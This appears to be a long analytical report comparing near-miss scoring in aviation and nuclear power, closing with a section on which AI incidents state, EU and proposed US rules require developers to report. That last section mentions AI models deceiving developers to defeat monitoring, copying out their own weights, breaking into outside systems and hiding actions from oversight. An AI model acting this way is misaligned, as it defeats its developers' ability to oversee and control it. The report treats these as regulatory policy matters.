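The regulation contains no data or derivation for the eight weights or the tenfold steps. The European Commission says only that it developed the method with EASA and the member states, through a network of safety analysts, and took account of compatibility with existing schemes. This suggests that the weights came from expert judgment, which might still be sound.

If the values were proportional to the chance of an accident, the weights would imply a failure rate for each barrier. Two points of weight correspond to a factor of ten, so each point corresponds to a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Ignoring the rounding into pairs, a barrier with weight *w* would fail once in every 10^(*w*/2) times that an event reached it. Late recovery would fail about 1 time in 3, situational awareness 1 in 10, a warning system 1 in 32 and design 1 in 316.

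If the tenfold steps reflect probability at all, real failure rates must roughly match these figures, although the Commission doesn't present them as failure rates. Some of the figures can be tested. An authority could count how often runway alarms sounded during real conflicts and how often crews obeyed them. If alarms failed 1 time in 5, the scheme would be greatly overstating their reliability.

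Adding the weights also treats the barriers as independent, because adding points on this scale is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. But barriers can fail together, like the two generators in the previous section. An overloaded controller might miss a conflict and then respond late to the alarm. The ERCS formula doesn't account for this, though an assessor who suspects a shared cause can mark both barriers as failed.

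### Two older methods

An airline working group called Airline Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) had already built a simpler method, Event Risk Classification. *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), a guide from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes the two questions an assessor answers: If the event had become an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome? How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that outcome? The assessor uses the answers to find a box in a four-by-four grid, with values from 1 for a harmless event up to 2,500.

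The first question in ARMS concerns the most credible accident, while the one in the ERCS concerns the worst. France's civil aviation safety authority (DSAC) points out in its *Guide classification du risque des comptes-rendus d'événements de sécurité* (2022) that these are not always the same. ARMS users also have to develop a barrier model for their own operation, while the ERCS gives everyone the same eight barriers, which makes events from different countries and parts of aviation easier to compare. But DSAC notes that assessors have to examine each operator's specific barriers closely to judge such general ones, and that the ERCS does not explain how.

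ICAO considers ARMS simple and useful but lists some weaknesses. The working group no longer meets, and nobody has reviewed the method since 2010. The method also models accidents as linear chains, whereas many safety researchers think they result from interactions across a whole system. The ERCS is open to the same criticism because it places its barriers in a fixed sequence.

EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organization, took a more detailed approach with its Risk Analysis Tool (RAT), which covers only air traffic management events. The *RAT Guidance Material* (2020) divides severity into the risk of collision and how much control people had over the situation.

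The assessor scores the risk of collision from how far apart the aircraft were and how fast they were closing. Suppose the rules require 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and two aircraft pass with 2.5 miles and 600 feet between them. They kept 50 percent of the horizontal minimum and 60 percent of the vertical one, and the assessor uses the better figure, 60 percent. For the closing speed, the assessor uses the worse of the horizontal and vertical rates.

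To score control, the assessor asks whether the controller detected the conflict, made a plan and carried it out, whether the alarms worked, and how the pilots responded. This part of the method is meant to account for luck, because two aircraft that pass close together may have been kept apart by the people controlling them or may have missed each other only by chance.

The RAT also includes an estimate of how likely a similar event is to happen again, which the ERCS leaves out. But DSAC notes that the RAT does not account for how many people could have died.

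The two methods also differ in how they handle missing information. RAT assessors who lack the facts, or who cannot agree, leave a criterion blank, and each blank lowers a reliability figure. If that figure is 70 percent or less, EUROCONTROL recommends recording the severity as "not determined." It also warns that the tool doesn't provide "the golden truth." It advises organizations to set up panels that can adjust a result, as long as they do so rarely and document why. The software can hide the running score from investigators so that it doesn't influence their answers.

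### Converting the older scores

Organizations can keep using ARMS or the RAT, so national authorities often need to convert the results to ERCS scores. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) sets the conversion rules. The severity letter comes from the event type and the aircraft's weight class, and the number comes from the ARMS rating of barrier effectiveness or the RAT's overall severity grade. Authorities must use this procedure to convert a standard ARMS or overall RAT score if the report has the necessary information. If it doesn't, they can work through the ERCS steps by hand. For other methods, they can use any conversion that gives an equivalent result.

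Some RAT scores don't convert directly to ERCS scores. If a score covers only the performance of the air traffic service on the ground, the assessor has to match its barriers to the ERCS barriers by hand. Scores for technical failures in air traffic systems don't convert at all.

Even a direct conversion can't add detail that the original method didn't collect. ARMS has four levels of barrier effectiveness and the RAT conversion uses four grades, while the ERCS has ten scores. Conversion can also change what a score means. An ARMS assessor rated the barriers before the most credible accident, but the converted rating is paired with a letter for the worst likely accident. A converted RAT score partly reflects distance and closing speed, which the ERCS doesn't measure. Analysts who add up scores from all three sources are therefore mixing somewhat different quantities.

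The regulation required each member state to report on its use of the ERCS on 31 March 2026, and requires another report every five years. EASA reviews the reports, which gives it a chance to check how well the conversions and the scheme itself are working.

### The American categories for runway incursions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway, into categories based largely on separation and time to react. In category A, the parties narrowly avoid a collision. Category B incursions have a significant potential for collision, and someone may have to react very quickly. In category C, the parties have ample time or distance to avoid a collision. Category D incursions have no immediate safety consequences.

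An assessor needs the information from both these categories and the ERCS, because events that get the same rating on one can differ on the other. Suppose that two runway conflicts both end with the aircraft 1,500 feet apart, one because a controller intervened early and the other by luck. A rating based mainly on distance may be the same for both, but the ERCS score would be X4 for the first and X1 for the second. Now suppose that pilots in two other conflicts brake at the last moment and stop 100 feet short in one and 1,500 feet short in the other. Both are X1s, although the first was plainly closer to a collision.

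The FAA has a more detailed tool, which it adapted from the RAT. *Risk Analysis Process Tool for Surface Loss of Separation Events* (Chang, 2015) describes how the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the FAA, revised the tool using data from 287 runway events. Of these events, 97.5 percent were in category C, so the categories alone would have done little to rank them.

The original tool gave the same separation score to every distance between 400 and 6,000 feet. Chang replaced this with a ten-point scale that ranked each distance against those in past events. The closest tenth, below about 468 feet, received the most points. This spreads out the scores, but they only show how close an event was relative to others. If every runway conflict became safer, a scale updated with the new data would still give the closest tenth the top score.

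Chang rescored 167 events with the new method, leaving out some of the new factors to keep the comparison fair. The risk level changed for 26 of them, about one in six, and a panel reviewed and accepted each change. The facts were the same, so the changes came entirely from the scoring rules. A regulator that attached consequences to a risk level would have treated those 26 events differently after the revision.

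The revised tool weights each control equally, but Chang suggested using simulations to set better weights. In earlier experiments at MITRE, researchers recreated runway conflicts with human participants and recorded how often each safeguard prevented the event. Similar experiments could also supply some of the missing evidence for the ERCS weights.

### Whether assessors would agree

An ERCS score depends heavily on which barrier the assessor judges to have stopped the event. Suppose three assessors read the same report of a runway conflict. The controller was starting to react when an alarm sounded, and the pilots braked hard. One assessor credits the controller, another the alarm and the third the pilots. If the later barriers were intact, their scores are X4, X3 and X1, and the highest value is 1,000 times the lowest.

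DSAC calls the RAT reproducible because it uses objective criteria. ICAO accepts that ARMS assessors need some subjective judgment, but considers this far less than an ordinary risk matrix requires, where assessors must also guess how often an event will occur. Neither organisation's guidance cites a trial in which several people scored the same events separately.

Researchers have run such trials on a related task, coding the causes of incidents with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), and the results conflict. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports low agreement in a small military air traffic control organization, both among controllers and among human factors specialists. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) recruited 125 safety professionals from various industries and found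 the system reliable, both between people and when the same person coded again. They also found that training affected the results. Choosing a cause is a different task from judging barriers, so neither result carries over directly to the ERCS. But because the results conflict, an authority has good reason to test its own assessors, which it could do fairly easily by giving several of them the same set of reports.

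Institutions could also disagree about scores. Pelchen-Medwed, a safety risk manager at EASA, suggested that accident investigators use red and high yellow scores to find serious incidents among the many reports they receive. The investigators could reuse the aviation authority's scores or score the reports themselves. Pelchen-Medwed advised each country to agree on which score takes precedence.

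### The ERCS beside the NRC's method

The ERCS treats a successful barrier much as the NRC's conditional core damage probability (CCDP) does. The barrier that stopped the event contributes only its fixed weight to the score, however well it performed.

The European method is much faster than the NRC's. French aviation organizations must send a first risk score within 72 hours of learning about an event and revise it as they find out more. A reactor's owner gets 30 days just to comment on the NRC's preliminary analysis. The ERCS also covers ten types of accident and a wide range of possible death tolls, while the NRC's precursor program has a single end state.

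The ERCS gains this speed by leaving out most of the differences between places. A warning system scores 3 points whether it fails 1 time in 10 or 1 time in 1,000, provided the assessor judges that it remained. An NRC analyst would put the actual failure rate into the model. The ERCS also has no equivalent of the exposure period, so the score is the same whether a runway alarm was out of service for an hour or a year.

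ERCS values are not probabilities. An X0, the accident itself, has a value of 1,000,000 and an X1 has a value of 100,000, but the regulation does not equate this ratio with a 10 percent chance that the X1 would have become the accident. Analysts can check the failure rates behind a CCDP, which is a probability, whereas an ERCS value has no unit. An authority can use ERCS values to decide which of two reports to read first, but it would need a separate justification for setting a threshold for regulatory action.

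## Whether precursor scores have predicted accidents

The simplest test of a near-miss score is whether high scores came before accidents. Nuclear power offers little data for this test, because only one American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island, has suffered severe core damage since 1969, when the precursor records begin. Aviation has had more accidents, and in two recent cases investigators have published what the authorities knew beforehand.

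Finding a precursor after an accident is weak evidence that precursor scores predict accidents. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) acknowledges that probably every serious event had a precursor "in some sense of the word." A score has to pick out the right events from thousands of others early enough for someone to act.

### The list of significant precursors in hindsight

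The NRC's July 2024 list of significant precursors contains 57 events that each scored at least 1 in 1,000. It omits the Three Mile Island accident, which did damage the core. Six of the entries show the range:

| Date | Plant | What went wrong | Score | When analysts scored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | Cable fire disabled safety systems | 0.4 | 1979–1982 |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse | Relief valve stuck open | 0.001 | 1979–1982 |
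| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | Instruments lost power and a steam generator ran dry | 0.3 | 1979–1982 |
| April 1978 | Three Mile Island 2 | Steam relief valves stuck open | 0.006 | 1979–1982 |
| February 1983 | Salem 1 | Automatic shutdown failed | 0.005 | 13 to 14 years later |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Reactor vessel lid corroded, among other faults | 0.006 | After the discovery |

Of the 57 events, 36 happened before the Three Mile Island accident. None of them had a score by then, because Minarick and Kukielka's project began almost three months after the accident. The delay for Salem was longer. When the NRC analyzed the events of 1982 and 1983, it acknowledged that plant owners might no longer remember the details.

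Even with hindsight, the scores don't single out Three Mile Island. Minogue ranked the 52 most significant events of 1969 to 1979, and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse came 44th. A stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island Unit 2 came 50th. It happened on 29 March 1978, one day after the reactor first started up and a year before the accident. That event scored just under 1 in 1,000, so it isn't on the NRC's current list. A regulator working down the ranking would have dealt with fires, instrument power and feedwater pumps long before reaching either valve.

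The most important gap in the models was operator error. Minogue wrote that risk analysis could readily predict the equipment failures at Three Mile Island, but that it did not adequately model an operator whose wrong action makes things worse. A score based on the assumption that operators will usually keep the emergency pumps running gives little weight to the discovery that the crew at Davis-Besse had learned to turn them off.

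Davis-Besse appears on the list seven times, more than any other reactor, and five of those events had happened by the middle of 1981. The plant lost its feedwater in 1985, an event that scored 1 in 100, and in 2002 workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the steel of the vessel lid, down to a thin inner lining. A plant's history of precursors may therefore help predict its future. But this is one plant, picked out after the fact, and Minarick and Kukielka found no apparent differences in the number of significant precursors between reactor types or vendors. The corrosion also went unreported for years, so it could not be scored during that time.

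### Adding up the scores to get an accident rate

Precursor scores can also serve to estimate how often accidents happen. The analyst adds up the conditional probabilities of all the events in a period and divides by the amount of operation:

estimated accident rate = (sum of conditional probabilities) ÷ (reactor-years)

Minarick and Kukielka used 432 reactor-years of American experience to estimate that one core is severely damaged every 220 to 590 reactor-years. They counted Three Mile Island as 1, because the core damage actually happened, the Browns Ferry fire as 0.39 and the loss of instruments at Rancho Seco as 0.25. Those three events add up to 1.64, or 0.0038 per reactor-year. Including the other events raised the rate to 0.0045, and allowing for double counting lowered it to 0.0017. These two rates are the ends of their estimated range. The average from the risk studies of individual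 plants published by then was about 0.0003, or one in 3,300.

Three events accounted for more than four-fifths of the higher figure, so it could not be precise. William Cottrell, who directed the center that did the work, wrote in the report's preface that the figure could be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 to 100.

In July 1982, soon after the estimate appeared, NRC official Novak sent a summary of it to the appeal board in the Rancho Seco licensing case because it bore directly on the probability of accidents (*Board Notification (BN-82-75)*). Novak added that the figure was a contractor's assessment, not the agency's position, and that changes the NRC had already required should remove about 85 percent of the risk.

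Two months later, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plant owners run, concluded that the estimate was 30 times too high. Its reviewers argued that the event trees left out equipment that could have helped, counted partial failures as complete ones, and gave operators too little credit for improvising. They also averaged the Three Mile Island accident over about 1,500 reactor-years of operation in the non-communist world.

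Minogue's staff accepted some of the criticism but not the factor of 30. INPO had added the extra reactor-years without looking for precursors in them, which increased the denominator without changing the numerator. It apparently got the factor of 30 by excluding Three Mile Island and comparing the sums of the remaining scores. When the staff compared similar calculations, the two sides' results differed by a factor of 4 to 7.

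On single events the gap was far wider. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, set out the two calculations for Browns Ferry. (They worked for the same company as Minarick and Kukielka, so the review was independent only of the two authors.) The fire had disabled the high-pressure pumps. To get water into the reactor, the operators had to open relief valves, let the pressure fall and use low-pressure pumps. Both sides used comparable event trees but disagreed about the chance that the crew would fail to restore each function:

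| Function | Minarick and Kukielka | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure water supply | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Lowering the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure water supply | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Core damage requires losing the first function and then either the second or the third. The left column gives 1.0 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1), or about 0.33. The right column gives 0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01), or about 0.0035. These results make up most of the published scores of 0.39 and 0.0036, which differ by a factor of more than 100. All six input probabilities are judgments about what a crew could have done. During the actual event, the relief valves failed closed at about 6 p.m. and the crew needed about three and a half hours to restore them, but water covered the fuel throughout.

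Some mistakes were factual. The owner of the small La Crosse plant in Wisconsin complained that the analysts had misunderstood its cooling systems. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where the analysts worked, agreed that correcting the error would cut one event's score from 0.018 to about 0.00012, far below the threshold for a significant precursor. The only La Crosse event among the 52 is a loss of outside power in March 1971, with a score of 0.018, and the NRC's 2024 list still includes it, at 0.02.

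### Counting the same accident more than once

INPO also objected to the method itself, because it added real failures to calculated ones. An invented example shows how the sum can go wrong. Suppose a plant has two barriers that must both act whenever outside power fails, and either one is enough to prevent an accident. In 100 power losses, barrier A fails 10 times and barrier B fails 5 times, but never together. If the barriers fail independently, the expected number of accidents is 100 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5. An analyst who scores every event and adds the results gets a different answer:

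| What happened | Events | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed, B worked | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| B failed, A worked | 5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Both worked | 85 | 0.005 | 0.425 |
| All events | 100 | | 1.425 |

The sum is nearly three times too high because the analyst counts the only possible accident here, A and B failing together, from three starting points. Each additional barrier makes the overcount worse. Minarick and Kukielka acknowledged that their upper figure might be as much as three times too high, and the NRC's reactor regulation office suspected that the error was considerably larger.

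That office proposed a fix in which the analyst divides each accident sequence into a part to be observed and a part to be calculated. The analyst has to choose the division before seeing the data, since choosing afterward would bias the result. In the example, the analyst might count only the events in which A failed and multiply that count by B's failure rate, which gives 10 × 0.05, the correct 0.5.

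Another repair uses the events only to estimate how often disturbances start and how often each barrier fails, then multiplies those figures once in an ordinary event tree. For pressurized-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, this gave 0.00067 per reactor-year with Minarick and Kukielka's failure rates and 0.00015 with INPO's. But this method discards the combinations of failures that really occurred. In May 1974, for example, all three emergency feedwater pumps at Turkey Point 3 in Florida failed to start in the same test, two of them because workers had overtightened the packing around the shafts. Multiplying three separate failure rates would make such a test look almost impossible.

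Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh addressed the problem in 1990 with Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and revises it as evidence arrives. The analyst counts each observation once for each unknown it is relevant to. For example, a near-miss in which the barrier held is evidence both that disturbances happen and that the barrier works.

Whether a near-miss raises or lowers the expected accident rate depends on what the analyst knew before. Suppose the analyst expects a disturbance once in 10 years and thinks the barrier fails 1 time in 10, so the expected accident rate is 0.01 a year. Both estimates rest on little evidence, equivalent to one disturbance in 10 years and one failure in 10 trials. In the next year a disturbance occurs and the barrier holds. The estimates become 2 disturbances in 11 years and 1 failure in 11 trials, and the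 expected accident rate rises by about two-thirds, to 0.0165. If the analyst had instead started with 100 disturbances in 1,000 years, the new one would hardly change the estimated disturbance rate, and the barrier's success would lower the expected accident rate slightly, to 0.0092.

This simple version still treats the barriers as unrelated. Later papers, including *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data* and *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998), address linked failures. The second notes that a safety system's chance of failure in normal conditions generally differs from its chance during an accident, so the analyst needs a starting belief about how the two are related. When data are scarce, that belief can strongly affect the result.

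It is hard to find evidence that the improved estimators forecast real accidents. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, compared several of them in a simulation. A simulation can show which formulas recover a known accident rate, but real plants may not behave like the simulated ones. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) demonstrates its method on a past accident, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster.

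### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

In one aviation case, a regulator estimated the risk before the next accident. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, the evening before. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew deal with it, and they reached Jakarta safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out important parts of what happened. Mechanics cleared the aircraft to fly again. This near-miss came about as close to an accident as one can, but the people who needed to judge it lacked the data.

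After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews instructions for handling the fault while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018 the FAA also estimated that, if left uncorrected, the aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The calculation assumed some 4,800 aircraft over 45 years. The aircraft kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, made the FAA's estimate widely known.

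The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes is alarming, but it implied only a small chance of another crash within a few months. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 45 years accumulates 216,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would be one in about 14,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service during the roughly four months between the two crashes, which comes to at most about 130 aircraft-years. At the FAA's rate, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1 percent, or perhaps 2 percent if the fleet took decades to reach full size. The instructions to pilots should have lowered that chance further.

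One crash can't prove that a 1 percent estimate was wrong, but two crashes among so few aircraft, less than two years after the model entered service, suggest that the FAA's figure was much too low. The FAA lacked the data before the first crash. Afterward it had the data and a score, and even that score was high enough to raise the question of grounding the fleet. At that point the FAA needed to act more strongly, and probably to be more pessimistic about how pilots would cope.

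### Close encounters near Washington National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. That March the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, issued urgent recommendations and reported how often airliners and helicopters had previously come close to each other there.

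| October 2021 to December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Commercial flights arriving or departing | 944,179 |
| Encounters closer than 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| Encounters closer than 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 |

The 85 closest encounters amount to about two a month. The NTSB also found that at least once a month on average from 2011 to 2024, a nearby helicopter set off a collision alarm instructing an airliner's pilots to climb or descend. A helicopter at the maximum altitude for its route could pass only about 75 feet below an aircraft landing on the approach the jet was using.

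The figures came from data that were available to the FAA before the collision. In January 2026, the NTSB determined the probable cause and faulted the FAA for placing the helicopter route so close to the approach path, for not regularly reviewing the routes and the available data, and for not acting on earlier recommendations.

Scoring might have made the pattern harder to ignore. Suppose an assessor had applied the ERCS to the 85 closest encounters and assumed that each involved a regional jet, with 20 to 100 possible deaths. If luck or a last-second maneuver was all that had prevented a collision, each encounter would be an S1, with a value of 50,000, and the total would be 4.25 million. If instead the pilots had seen each other in good time, but no alarm was available so close to the ground, each would be an S2 and the total would be 425,000. An actual collision of that size has a value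 of 500,000, so even the lower total is close to that of an accident.

The two readings give scores that differ tenfold, though, and radar data show only how far apart the aircraft were, not whether anyone had seen the danger. To know which score was right, an authority would have to interview crews and controllers after roughly two encounters a month at this one airport.

### How people judge near-misses that ended well

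Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have studied why people fail to act on such warnings. In experiments for *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA staff and aerospace contractors to evaluate the manager of a fictional unmanned space mission. The manager, pressed for time, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and gone without an outside review.

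Each participant read one of three endings. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft happened to be aligned with the sun so that it could keep sending data. In the third, the same problem occurred with a different alignment, and the spacecraft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in all three. Participants rated the manager whose spacecraft was saved by its alignment about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and well above the one who lost the spacecraft.

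In another experiment, participants controlling a rover on Mars had to decide whether to keep driving when a dust storm was forecast. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. Everyone was given the same odds of damage, but the earlier escapes seem to have made those odds feel less threatening.

Later work with Matthew Cronin found that the description of a near-miss can reverse the effect. People who imagined a house that had escaped several hurricanes were less inclined to buy flood insurance. They became more cautious when the description also made clear how close the house had come to being damaged, for example by mentioning damage next door.

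The participants made hypothetical choices with little at stake, and a regulator's staff may judge more carefully. Still, the experiments are a good reason to score events by a written method. Both the nuclear and the European schemes would give the manager little or no credit for the lucky alignment with the sun. The experiments did not test whether giving people such a score would change their decisions, and the 737 MAX case shows that a score may not be enough.

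### Ranking events, finding weak barriers and forecasting

In its review, INPO rescored 48 of the 52 significant events, which provides a check on Minogue's view that precursor scores are most reliable for ranking events. Only four of Minarick and Kukielka's ten highest-ranked events are also in INPO's top ten, and Rancho Seco falls from third to around sixteenth. Across all 48 events, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation.

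INPO lowered the score of every event it re-evaluated except the one ranked 44th, which in Minogue's list is the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. It raised that event's score from about 1 in 800 to as much as 1 in 100, second only to the Three Mile Island accident. By then, its reviewers knew that a stuck valve could lead to such an accident.

The two sides agreed more on which events deserved attention. Using its own screening standards, INPO classed 38 of the 52 events as significant. Since the 52 came from about 19,400 reports, the scoring had worked well for selecting events. The record supports using scores to choose a few dozen events for close study, but a regulator shouldn't put much weight on whether an event ranks tenth or thirtieth.

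The evidence is stronger that precursors expose weak barriers. Minarick and Kukielka estimated from eight events that emergency feedwater systems fail about 1 in 900 times they are needed. The Reactor Safety Study had put the rate at about 1 in 27,000. INPO thought the new figure was too high, but its own estimate, about 1 in 4,700, was still nearly six times the older one. The failures also revealed faults that analysis on paper had missed. Basin and colleagues noticed that more than half of them had occurred at Westinghouse plants whose feedwater systems an NRC reliability study had rated as fairly good.

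Some of these faults recurred. In April 1974 operators at Point Beach in Wisconsin found that strainers feeding the emergency pumps were 95 percent clogged, and in November 1975 the same thing happened at Kewaunee, also in Wisconsin. Two years after Rancho Seco lost power to its instruments, Crystal River in Florida did too, and a relief valve opened and stayed open. This time the operator recognized that the instruments were unreliable and left the emergency pumps running. Owners later removed the strainers and improved the power supplies. An engineer could have learned from each event without knowing whether it scored 0.03 or 0.003.

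Forecasting has the least support. Since 1979, American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another severely damaged core. If Minarick and Kukielka's range had continued to apply, there would have been roughly 7 to 18 such accidents. Minarick and Kukielka had warned against projecting the range forward, because plants were already changing in response to Three Mile Island. A preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, at 0.00025 per reactor-year, though the follow-up study for those years could not show that all the underlying improvements were statistically significant. At that rate, one would expect about one accident in 4,000 reactor-years, with a 37 percent chance of none. The absence of accidents is consistent with that estimate, but an estimate ten times lower would fit even better. A regulator can use a precursor score to justify examining an event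 and the barrier that failed, but has little basis in the record for telling a plant's owner how likely the next accident is.

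## Which AI near-misses get reported

A regulator can score only the events it knows about. Reactor owners must report certain failures even if nobody was harmed, but AI developers mostly have to report an event only after it has caused harm. Only one US state law on frontier AI was in force in early December 2026. Only one of that law's reporting triggers can apply to an event that caused no harm, and it applies when a model deceives the company that built it.

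### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

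The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The wording below comes from the copy in AGORA's online archive, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what it produces.

| Event | Operative words | What the trigger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to the weights, changes them or takes them | "results in death or bodily injury" | Harm |
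| A catastrophic risk comes true | "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm |
| People lose control of the model | "causing death or bodily injury" | Harm |
| The model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Evidence of raised risk |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

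None of these triggers applies just because a safeguard failed. If thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet hurt anyone, the developer does not have to report the theft. Nor does it have to report a user who tricks a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent and then does nothing with the answer. The deception trigger covers only cases where a model deceives its developer, and here the user deceived the model.

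The deception trigger also depends on how much the event raised the risk of a catastrophe, which is roughly what a precursor score measures. The law gives no method for judging this, and the developer judges first. If the developer decides the risk did not rise materially, the state never receives the facts it would need to disagree. For reactors, the NRC's reviewers judge how much an event raised the risk.

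Legislators narrowed the California law to address opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

New York and Illinois have copied California's four reporting triggers almost word for word. New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the state's law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both take effect on 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident from when they have good reason to believe it has occurred.

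New York's law also creates an office that can write further rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. The office might use this power to ask for near-miss reports without a new law, though a developer could argue that the legislature intended the power to be narrower.

The largest developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary might mention a near-miss, but it describes risk in general, and a scorer needs the facts of a particular event.

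Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Under the California triggers, a developer would have to report such a break-in only if it injured someone, caused catastrophic damage or involved deceiving the developer. The report concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

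The California Office of Emergency Services' annual *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, first due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymized totals. The law exempts the incident reports themselves from public records requests, so outside researchers won't be able to score them.

### The European rules

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The list is broader than California's, but one of the listed outcomes must have occurred for an incident to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems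 for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also finds the definition somewhat ambiguous.

The Commission's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, goes a little further. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody was hurt. Such breaches include the theft of the model's weights and the model copying itself out.

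The Code also requires the most detailed reports. Signatories must describe the chain of events and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and include near-miss data that seem connected to the incident. A scorer could use all of this, but the AI Office receives the near-miss data only if a serious incident follows.

### Two bills in Congress

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would make more no-harm events reportable. Neither is law.

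The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from California's four triggers but removes the words about death and injury. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or any loss of control of a model would each be reportable on its own. Both require only a failed safeguard. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that, with the deception trigger, three of the four triggers require no harm. The bill leaves "loss of control" undefined, so developers could disagree about whether a model that broke into an outside system while following instructions was out of control.

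The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since revised it, so the July definitions may not be final.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would go further by requiring developers to report within seven days any behavior suggesting that a model was trying to evade oversight or circumvent safeguards, even if the attempt failed. Developers would also have to report unauthorized access to weights, theft attempts that had a credible chance of success, and evidence of increased risk, such as the discovery that a model could speed up the development of weapons or major cyberattacks.

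This bill also has an explicit near-miss clause, which covers a serious incident that was reasonably likely but was "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards, controls, or mitigations" of the developer. The bill's examples of such circumstances include a user's lack of ability or intent to do harm.

Four invented events show how differently the rules would work:

| Invented event | California, New York, Illinois | EU Act and Code | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) |
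|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights but have not used them | No | Yes, if the developer signed the Code | Yes | Yes |
| A user gets weapon instructions but lacks the skill to use them | No | No | No | Probably |
| In ordinary use, a model hides its actions from its developer's monitoring | If it shows materially raised risk | No | If it shows materially raised risk | Yes |
| A filter fails for a week, but a second filter catches every dangerous answer | No | No | No | Probably not |

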